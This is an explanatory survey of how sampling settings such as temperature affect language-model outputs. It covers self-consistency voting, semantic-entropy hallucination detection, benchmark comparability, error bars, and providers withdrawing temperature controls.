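Agreement among repeated answers is more useful for choosing one than for proving that it is true. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed asking a model the same question many times and returning the most common answer. Their method, self-consistency, needs randomness because the answers would otherwise be almost the same.

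The prompt contains a few solved problems with their reasoning written out. The program samples many replies, typically 40, each with its own reasoning, then counts the final answers and ignores the reasoning. Suppose the problem is to find the total cost of three tickets at £12 each plus a single £5 booking fee. Ten replies might give £41 six times, £51 twice by adding the fee to every ticket, and £36 twice by leaving it out. The program returns the most common answer, £41, which is correct.

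Voting combines all the routes that end in the same answer, so it can find a likely answer that greedy decoding misses, such as Mary Clark in the earlier village school example.

Wang and colleagues tested Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model answered 56.5% correctly with greedy decoding. Accuracy rose to 74.4% when they took the most common answer among 40 replies, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-k set to 40. The gain was smaller on a set of commonsense questions, where accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. Giving more weight to replies that the model assigned a higher probability did not help.

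A simple calculation shows when voting works. Suppose each reply is right with probability 0.6, there is only one possible wrong answer, and the replies are independent. A majority of five is right if three, four or five replies are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

With 25 replies, the figure rises to 85%. If each reply instead has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 15% of the time. Voting makes the most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether it is true or false. Lowering the temperature had the same effect on single tokens in the earlier examples.

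In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared the accuracy of a single reply with that of a vote among 64 replies on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama 3 8B. For example, if a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, the correct answer will win fewer than 5% of such votes.

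Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it rose a great deal on a few questions. Bahuguna tried to predict when to vote, using either the agreement among a few replies or the entropy of their tokens. Neither approach did noticeably better than voting on every question.

These were small models working on very hard questions. At the other extreme, a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with newer models the gains levelled off after a few replies, and accuracy sometimes fell when more were added. The amount of generated text keeps growing with each reply, so 40 replies require about 40 times as much as one.

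### Votes among reasoning models

The calculation above assumed a single wrong answer, but wrong answers often differ from each other. Suppose again that each reply is right with probability 0.4, but that no two wrong answers ever match. Two correct replies out of five are then enough to win, so the vote is right at least 66% of the time instead of 32%. The accuracy of voting therefore depends on how often errors coincide, as well as on how common they are.

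Althoubi measured this in Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same parameters. Two sizes of the model answered 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice questions eight times each at T = 0.6. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter version on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

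This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the replies were correct, from 37% to 14%. In Althoubi's tests of other models on the 500 mathematics problems, a vote among eight replies removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. The reasoning models had fewer errors to remove, so their accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

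Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes by signs of confidence, across eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Self-consistency needs short answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or letters. Exact matching would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) solves this by grouping answers by meaning, then uses the groups to estimate how likely a model is to be guessing.

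The program draws several answers to a question, ten in the main experiments. A second language model compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. A developer can set a threshold above which the chatbot declines to answer or warns the user.

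Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D. Suppose seven of ten answers name G12C and three name G12D, however they are worded. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the program can use these shares instead, which gives an entropy of 0.61. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30.

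They tested the method on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, using general-knowledge, biology and mathematics questions. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated by counting every wording as a separate answer.

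The program can group answers incorrectly. In one case, a model was asked when a television service launched, and some answers gave only the year while others gave the full date. The program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely guess.

For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The semantic entropy of these answers separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. This method can check a long reply for guesses, but it takes many extra requests.

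Semantic entropy can't detect a false answer that the model gives consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025) in which a model sometimes repeated the same error in all fifteen samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for those errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.88 for other errors. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58.

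Huang and colleagues measured 0.78 for models before post-training and 0.51 afterwards, and they attribute the failure to post-training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the 2024 experiments were post-trained too. Another possible reason is that they studied confident errors, which semantic entropy tends to miss. How well semantic entropy works for a deployer therefore depends on whether the model's errors are mostly guesses or mostly mistakes it repeats consistently.

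### The temperature of the warning

Semantic entropy also depends on the temperature used to draw the answers. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1. The entropy is 0.61. At T = 0.6, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20, and the entropy drops to 0.50. A program that flags scores above 0.55 would flag the question at T = 1 but not at T = 0.6. At T = 0, apart from the numerical differences described earlier, the entropy is zero for every question, so the program would flag none of them.

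*HACK* (2025) reports this effect in Mistral models, where more false answers looked certain at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a lower temperature reduces every score but keeps their order, AUROC stays the same, and a developer only needs to choose a new threshold.

A comparison on medical questions suggests that the order is fairly stable. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open-weight models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, including cardiology, paediatrics and speech therapy. They drew ten replies per question at top-p 0.9 and grouped them by the option chosen. They also shuffled the options for each reply, so a model that always favoured the same position would appear inconsistent.

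Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 had little effect on the models' accuracy ranking or on how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. At 1.0, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral 7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model.

DeepSeek-R1-70B was the exception. Both its accuracy and its calibration got worse at the higher temperature. At T = 1, it had the best AUROC of the ten models but the largest gap between its confidence, calculated from the entropy, and its accuracy. Its scores were good for deciding which answers a doctor should check first, but poor as estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. The decline may have occurred because a reasoning model writes a long chain of steps, which gives random draws more chances to introduce errors. However, the other reasoning model in the test did not show the same decline, and Testoni and Calixto call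 for tests at more temperatures.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that adjusting the temperature to better calibrate a model's token probabilities helped semantic entropy separate right answers from wrong ones.

Reasoning models may allow a check that takes less computation because it needs only one reply. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in the models' reasoning, then trained a simple formula to predict errors from these counts. On the more common specialties, the formula did almost as well as semantic entropy for both reasoning models, but on the less common ones it worked well only for DeepSeek-R1-70B.

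Such signals need testing on the exact model and mode in use. In Althoubi's experiment with Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer's tokens suggested a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when reasoning was on.

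## How do sampling settings skew evaluations?

Changing only the temperature can reverse which of two models scores higher on a test. Suppose model A gives the right one-token answer a probability of 0.6 on 70% of questions and 0.3 on the rest, while model B gives it 0.9 on 65% of questions and 0.05 on the rest. For both models, a wrong answer is the most likely one on the remaining questions. With greedy decoding, A scores 70% and B scores 65%. At T = 1, A's score drops to 51%, calculated as in the earlier section on false statements, while B's is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.05, or 60%.

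Both scores are valid. The greedy score measures how often a model ranks the right answer first, and the sampled score measures how often a person who gets one random reply would see that answer. B takes the lead at quite a low temperature. If each question has only one possible wrong answer, B is already ahead by 64% to 53% at T = 0.5.

### A lower temperature in disguise

In 2017 and 2018, many researchers tried to improve text generation with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network generates text, a second learns to distinguish that text from human writing, and the first learns to make the two harder to tell apart. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared GANs with ordinary language models, which learn only to predict the next word.

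One common test used an artificial language produced by a small network with random parameters. The network could calculate the exact probability of any text in that language, so researchers could score a model on how improbable its output was. The table shows the published scores for four of the new systems and an ordinary model.

| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, T = 1 | 9.40 |
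| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, T = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, T = 0.001 | 4.58 |

The new systems seemed to improve steadily on the ordinary model until someone lowered the ordinary model's temperature. This comparison also shows a flaw in the test, because a model can score well at near-zero temperature even though it writes the same sequence every time. For example, after training on news articles, the ordinary model at T = 0 kept writing that a company's shares had risen 1.5 percent.

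Caccia and colleagues found that a model's output became much less random as soon as GAN training began. This raises quality scores, as lowering the temperature does, and a test that ignores diversity can't be used to distinguish the two. They proposed a temperature sweep, in which the tester generates text at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity, so that each model gets a curve instead of a single point. On news sentences, the ordinary model's quality was higher than every GAN's at any given level of diversity, even though they had tried only one sixth as many configurations for it as for the GAN they built themselves.

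Their measures of quality were crude. When they set the temperature so that the ordinary model's phrases overlapped with real news as much as other real news did, many of its sentences made little sense as a whole. But two different pairs of measures gave the same ranking. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same temperature sweep on a newer GAN, which came much closer to ordinary models and slightly outperformed them on one measure.

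### Greedy and sampled scores

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Each sampled score is an average of 16 to 128 runs. The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from earlier sections.

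| Model | Programming, greedy | Programming, sampled | Mathematics, greedy | Mathematics, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.6% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.7% | 48.2% | 83.5% | 72.0% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 64.6% | 49.3% | 85.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 31.8% | 67.6% | 64.4% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 55.5% | 36.4% | 82.9% | 81.0% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 48.2% | 35.7% | 74.5% | 73.1% |
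| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 25.9% | 45.9% | 42.0% |

In programming, Llama 3 8B was ten points ahead of Yi-1.5 6B with greedy decoding but four points behind it with sampling. In mathematics, Qwen2 7B was nine points ahead of the same Yi model with greedy decoding but one point behind with sampling. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Qwen2 7B led Llama 3 8B by 32.7 to 29.6 with greedy decoding, while Llama led by 26.2 to 23.8 with sampling.

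Sampling changed scores much less on multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which agrees with the results on factual questions in an earlier section. AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests, was the only benchmark where sampling generally raised scores. Six of the seven models scored higher, but five of those six gained a point or less.

A model can also get a problem right under greedy decoding by luck. In one GSM8K problem, a boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost per class attended goes above $10. He has to attend six, so he can miss four. Qwen2 7B's greedy reply gave the right number, but got it by subtracting the price of a class, $6, from 10. A test that checks only the final number in the greedy reply would count the problem as solved, even though 89% of the 128 replies Song and colleagues sampled were wrong.

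The gap can be far smaller in newer models than in these older ones. *ToolFailBench* (2026), which tests how models use software tools, reports that the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 75.47% at T = 0 and 75.60% with sampling. A tester can't assume the gap is small without measuring both settings on the model in question.

### Small tests and lucky runs

A score also depends on chance, and small tests leave a great deal of room for it. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

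√(s(1 − s)/n)

AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that developers often use to demonstrate reasoning models, has 30 questions. A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 68%.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models on AIME 2024 and two other sets of mathematics problems. They ran each model 20 times, changing only the random seed, and report that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. They call these figures standard deviations, but if a model answers each of the 30 AIME questions independently, the standard deviation between runs can't be more than about 9 points. The highest figures are therefore probably differences in score between runs. In their final results for AIME 2024, no standard deviation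 was above 8.9 points.

Even when averaged over seeds, accuracy varied by up to 15% across temperatures from 0 to 1 and by up to 8% across top-p values. Running the same model on different computers also changed its score by up to 8%.

In these experiments, higher temperatures gave the best accuracy, though the scores were less stable. Song and colleagues had found the opposite for mathematics. The difference may come from reply length, since a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and greedy decoding sometimes gets stuck in a loop. In *ToolFailBench*, sampling reduced looping replies from 34 to 22 per thousand. A tester who uses greedy decoding for every model because it seems neutral may put reasoning models at a disadvantage.

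Developers also choose different settings when they test their own models. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings behind published AIME scores. DeepSeek tested its small reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and averaged 64 runs. OpenThinker's developers used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, and averaged five runs. LIMO's developers ran their model once, with greedy decoding. Anyone comparing these scores is therefore partly comparing settings.

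They then retested many models in the same way, with ten runs each on AIME and the best settings they could find for each model. The developers of Open-RS, a set of three models made by further training a small DeepSeek model, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. In the retest, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original. A similar model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and also did better on the other tests, so some of the reported progress was real.

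### Several attempts at one problem

Programming tests often allow a model more than one attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k independent attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The best temperature for this measure tends to rise with k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that for a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, an early programming model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. This could happen if, for example, half of the problems in a test are easy for the model and half are hard, and a higher temperature makes the model less reliable on the easy ones but lets it occasionally solve the hard ones.

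| | T = 0.2 | T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, easy problems | 60% | 40% |
| Chance per attempt, hard problems | 0.1% | 2% |
| Pass@1 | 30% | 21% |
| Pass@100 | 55% | 93% |

With a hundred attempts, the model solves every easy problem at either temperature, so any difference in score comes from the hard ones. On those, it mostly repeats the same wrong program at T = 0.2.

The differences can be large. In *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022), the prompt and temperature that worked best for a single attempt by Codex scored 16 points below the best settings at pass@10 and 43 points below the best at pass@100. But too much randomness can hurt even when a model gets many attempts. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 lowered the pass@100 score of a model with 2.7 billion parameters.

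The pattern also appears in LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports that as the temperature rose from the lowest setting, LLaDA's pass@5 score on HumanEval rose from 45.7% to 59.6%, while its pass@1 score fell to 40.2%. At the highest setting, pass@5 dropped to 13.7% and pass@1 to 4.3%.

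*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* gives the most detailed data, from about 1,500 replies to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The success rate on nearly every question had a single peak, which was at temperature zero if greedy decoding solved the question and at some positive temperature if it didn't. Any fixed temperature scored about 10% below the best possible mix of temperatures for at least some values of k in pass@k. Choosing a single temperature to suit each k recovered most of that loss. A leaderboard that reports both pass@1 and pass@100 at one temperature will therefore understate at least one of them for many models.

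Choosing the best temperature for each k can make comparisons unfair in a different way. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) did this for most models, but tested GPT-4 only with greedy decoding because of time and cost. The other models' scores therefore include any gain from picking the best of several temperatures, an advantage GPT-4 didn't have.

Pass@k is a poor measure of factual reliability. Using it assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt, which is reasonable if a program can run the code and check the result. But someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday and gets a hundred dates can't tell which one is right. On questions with four options, random guessing gives a pass@10 score of 94%.

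### What leaderboards leave out

Rankings of chatbots usually compare preferences or count errors, and each approach misses something that sampling affects. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two influential preference rankings. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades replies in two-turn conversations. In Chatbot Arena, visitors see replies from two models and vote for the better one. GPT-4's verdicts closely matched people's, but both judged which reply was better, and earlier sections showed that raters can like a false reply. Neither ranking measures diversity between conversations, so a chatbot that gave every visitor the same excellent poem could come first in both.

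A hallucination leaderboard ranks models by how often they state something false or unsupported. If its organisers use greedy decoding, they measure errors in each model's most probable answer. They would rank model A above model B in the opening example, even though B gives fewer false answers at T = 1. Such a ranking also doesn't measure how varied or interesting the replies are, and a model can rank well by declining to answer.

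Hallucination tests can be hard to repeat when they don't fix the sampling settings. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared twenty models on questions about supplied financial text, and an AI judge checked their answers against that text. Each model ran at its provider's default temperature, which the paper lists as a limitation because nobody can be sure of repeating the test under the same conditions.

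An AI judge is also a language model, and its verdicts can change. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), one judge gave a different verdict on 16.2% of items when it graded them again at temperature zero. Overall results can be much steadier. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), the judges' overall scores changed by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in an average, but they matter if the judge chooses which reply a customer sees.

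### Which setting should a test use?

Testers seem to disagree about which temperature to use. *ToolFailBench* used a temperature of 0 for every model. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used 0.3, and *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests advice to people with personal problems, used 0.7. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) ran models on 56 benchmarks at 1.0.

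All of these used the same setting for every model, but that doesn't make the models equally random. Post-training can act much like a lower temperature, as explained in an earlier section, so a shared setting can favour one model for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* defends its choice of sampling settings partly by citing Renze and Guven, who found no significant effect of temperature between 0 and 1. But they tested multiple-choice problems, while several of the paper's 56 benchmarks test how models respond to harmful requests. Safety test results do vary with sampling. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a model whose violation rate changed by up to 48 percentage points across temperatures.

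Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model separately and then keeping them for every task. This shows what a model can do when it is set up well. As in the dispute over min-p, the comparison is fair only if the tester tries the same number of settings for each model. The tester should also tune the settings on questions that are not in the final test.

The third option is to use the settings people will encounter, which are often the ones the developer recommends. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) did this for every model except one OLMo model, which ran at T = 1 without truncation instead of the recommended T = 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. The researchers repeated four of their planned tests on OLMo models at the recommended settings to check whether the choice mattered.

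The right sampling settings for an evaluation depend on what the result is for. A company choosing a model for its product should test at the settings the product will use. A public ranking of chatbots is probably most useful to readers if it uses the default settings, because few people who chat with a model change them. Someone who claims that a new training method or decoding rule is better needs to test across a range of temperatures.

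### When testers can't choose

Testers can't control the temperature on several current models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, sent a temperature of zero with every request, but not every model used it. OpenAI's service returns an error if a direct request to one of its reasoning models includes a temperature. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model and causes no error, so a tester who didn't read the documentation might never find out.

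*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) left GPT-5.4 at its default settings because it accepted neither temperature nor top-p, and reported the spread of results over many runs. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, used providers' defaults throughout and describes its leaderboard as a dated snapshot, not a fixed ranking. Testers don't always know what the defaults are. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) queried models from several providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on one morning in September 2026 and recorded their decoding settings as unknown.

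Reports about the same model can conflict. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* sent a temperature of 0.7 to two GPT-5.4 models and received no errors in its 460 requests. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 at five temperatures from 0 to 1. These researchers may have used a mode or service that accepts the setting, or the service may have ignored it, as DeepSeek's does.

This makes it hard to interpret a finding that temperature has no effect. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, GPT-5.4 assessed the quality of written software requirements and correctly passed 76% of the sound ones at T = 0, 75% at 0.3, and 78% at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The results would look much the same if the setting had done nothing. A tester can check this by sending a request with many possible answers, such as one for an unusual first name, fifty times at T = 0 and fifty times at T = 1. If the replies are equally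 varied at both settings, the provider is probably ignoring the temperature.

When only some models allow changes to sampling settings, testing those models can still indicate how much the settings affect results. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) used default settings in its main experiment, then varied temperature and top-p on the two models that allowed it. Changing the settings shifted its measure of similarity between arguments by at most 0.02, while the gap between Chinese and English debates was about 0.04 to 0.08. Decoding settings alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, at least in those two models.

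### Repeats and error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two kinds of chance in a test score. A tester could have picked other questions, and the model could have given other answers to the same questions. If x is a model's true chance of getting a question right, σ² is the variance of its score on repeated answers to one question, and it answers each of n questions K times, then

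variance of the average score = (variance of x + average σ² / K) / n

Repeating the test reduces only the second part. Miller gives an example where the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance of x is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. On a test of 30 questions, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one answer per question, 6.5 with four and 5.8 with ten. No number of repeats can bring it below 5.3. Asking 300 different questions once each takes as many replies as asking 30 questions ten times, but lowers the standard error to 2.9.

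Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs. In the same example, if each question has only two possible answers, greedy decoding gets the same half of the questions right every time. The score doesn't vary between runs, but its standard error is still 9.1 points because it depends entirely on which questions the tester happened to pick. Greedy decoding can also change the score itself. If the true chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average is 67% with sampling and 75% with greedy decoding. These objections don't apply when the tester wants to know how a model behaves at temperature zero, for instance because a product will run that way.

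Two models tend to score poorly on the same questions, so Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences, instead of comparing two averages. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance without any extra testing.

If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong, so ten questions on one passage give less information than ten on separate passages. On the DROP reading test, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when treating all questions as independent and 1.34 when accounting for shared passages. Tighidet and colleagues, who asked several questions about each document, accounted for this by resampling whole documents to calculate their confidence intervals.

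Repeated runs matter most when a model's output is a conclusion that someone might act on. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models analysed simulated financial data and reached a yes-or-no conclusion. For three current models, two runs on the same data disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. For such cases, *Beyond Leaderboards* proposes that testers report a difference between two systems as an effect only if it is larger than the spread among repeated runs, and that they label any result from a single run "unreplicated".

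### What to report

Two sets of guidelines from autumn 2026 agree on most of the details that readers need. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), which covers software engineering research, calls for the number of runs, how the researchers decided when to stop, a measure of how much the results varied, and a confidence interval. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls for the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the software, and the date of access for models used online.

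The second set also changes what counts as repeating a result. Because a model may never produce the same text twice, a replication succeeds if its estimates fall within margins the researchers chose in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average. This works even when only the provider can set the model's temperature, as long as the original researchers ran their test several times and reported the spread.

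*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four open-weight models to search a sample of 15,600 annual reports by US companies for debt covenants, which are conditions that lenders place on borrowers. The paper gives the temperature for each model (0.7 for two and 1.0 for the others, as their developers recommend), so another researcher could run the same test. But each model read each report only once, so readers can't tell whether a disagreement between two models came from a lasting difference between them or a chance draw in one reply.

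Running each model a second time on a few hundred of the reports would help separate real differences between the models from chance. If two models gave different answers on 8% of reports, and each model's two runs differed on 5%, most of the apparent difference between the models would be due to chance.

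## Should deployers tune decoding by task?

A deployer, meaning a person or company that builds a product on a language model, should usually start with the settings that the model's maker recommends, and change them for a task only if a test on that task shows a benefit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped supporting changes to temperature in many of their recent models, but their customers can still change the prompt, the documents they supply and the amount of reasoning. In the experiments described so far, changing the prompt increased variety more than raising the temperature did, and supplying documents improved accuracy more than lowering the temperature did.

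### The usual advice

The usual advice to developers is to set a low temperature for facts and code and a high one for conversation and fiction. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* recommends lower temperatures for prompts that call for a less open-ended or creative reply. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* adds that developers can try a higher temperature if replies are too generic, and that replies at temperature zero are mostly, but not completely, repeatable.

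In 2025, DeepSeek's documentation for developers gave a number for each kind of task. The middle column of the table shows these numbers.

| Use | Temperature to request | Temperature applied by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 0 | 0 |
| Data cleaning and analysis | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| General conversation | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Translation | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Fiction and poetry | 1.5 | 0.8 |

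The last column follows from a conversion that DeepSeek described when it updated its V3 model in March 2025. Many customers left the temperature at the default of 1.0, but DeepSeek considered 0.3 the best value for the model, so its service multiplied requested temperatures up to 1 by 0.3 and subtracted 0.7 from higher ones.

A developer who applied the advice for fiction to another company's model would have used a temperature of 1.5, nearly twice the 0.8 that DeepSeek-V3 ran at. In the earlier example with 128,000 irrelevant tokens, the calculation gives about one irrelevant word in six at 1.5 and fewer than one in 500,000 at 0.8.

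After the conversion, DeepSeek's advice fits much of the evidence for models that answer without reasoning first. Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding beat sampling at T = 1 in programming and school mathematics for all seven models they tested. In Kong and Lin's tests of conversation, the best fixed temperature was 0.7, close to the 0.6 in the table.

The advice for mathematics doesn't apply to reasoning models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that small reasoning models scored best at higher temperatures. DeepSeek recommended a temperature of 0.6 for its R1 model to avoid endless repetition and incoherent text, though its service later ignored the temperature setting for its reasoning model.

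Temperature also helps less with facts and fiction than the usual advice suggests. In the earlier experiments, changing it between 0 and 1 had only small effects on recent models' short factual answers and on the range of ideas in their replies.

A list of tasks also leaves out how the deployer will use the replies. On the same kind of programming problem, Codex did best at a much higher temperature when it had a hundred attempts than when it had one.

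### Fewer models accept the settings

The table shows how the largest American providers treat temperature and top-p in recent models.

| Provider | Models | Effect of setting temperature or top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and later, including Opus 5 | Any value other than the default causes an error |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not supported unless reasoning is off |
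| Google | Gemini 3 (first models) | Works, but Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | None |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Google tells developers to remove both settings |

Anthropic also rejects changes to top-k. Most of its code libraries still define the three settings to support older models, so a developer may not notice a problem until a request fails. Anthropic recommends guiding the newer models through prompting. It adds that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical replies from the older models, which agrees with the experiments on repeated answers.

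OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" option, so a deployer who wants to set the temperature has to use another model and give up reasoning.

Developers also can't request token probabilities when reasoning is on. A program that calculates semantic entropy then has to count how many answers share each meaning instead of weighting the answers by probability.

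Google withdrew control of Gemini's decoding settings in stages. Models released after the early Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision no longer let developers set top-k, and Google Cloud suggested adjusting top-p to get similar results. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0. On 21 July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released the same day, ignore all three settings, and Google announced that later generations would return an error instead.

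Gemini 4 Argon followed in October. In its migration checklists for Gemini 4, Google Cloud tells developers to remove the three settings, along with penalties on repeated words and requests for more than one reply at a time. The checklists specify an error for an outdated reasoning setting but not for temperature, so developers can't tell from them whether a request that still sets temperature will fail or run with that setting ignored.

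A setting that a provider ignores can be harder to deal with than one it rejects. In May 2026, users in the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* reported that the temperature and topP controls had disappeared for that model, but that developers could still change the settings through the API. On 8 October, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the users were right, an application running at a temperature of 0.2 lost that setting without a code change or an error message.

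Google has also been slow to update its documentation. A July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still presents the settings as a way to control randomness and diversity. As late as December, the migration guide that told developers to remove the settings also included a general tip to experiment with them. A deployer can test how temperature affects a model by comparing many replies at two temperatures, as the previous section described.

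### Reasons and objections

When Google first advised against changing the temperature, it said that earlier models often benefited from tuning, but that it had optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default. It warned that temperatures below 1.0 could cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google later explained that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". OpenAI's guide lists the settings as unsupported without giving a reason.

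Many developers suspect that the cause is how companies train reasoning models. In one common form of training, the model makes many random attempts at a problem, and the training program makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. If all the attempts use a temperature of 1, training favours steps that work well at that temperature, and they might work less well at another. This explanation is an inference. Google's statement that it optimized the model for the default is compatible with it but doesn't describe the training.

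There is better evidence for the danger of looping. In both Roig's experiment and *ToolFailBench*, looping was more common under greedy decoding than with sampling. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens also has many chances to enter a loop.

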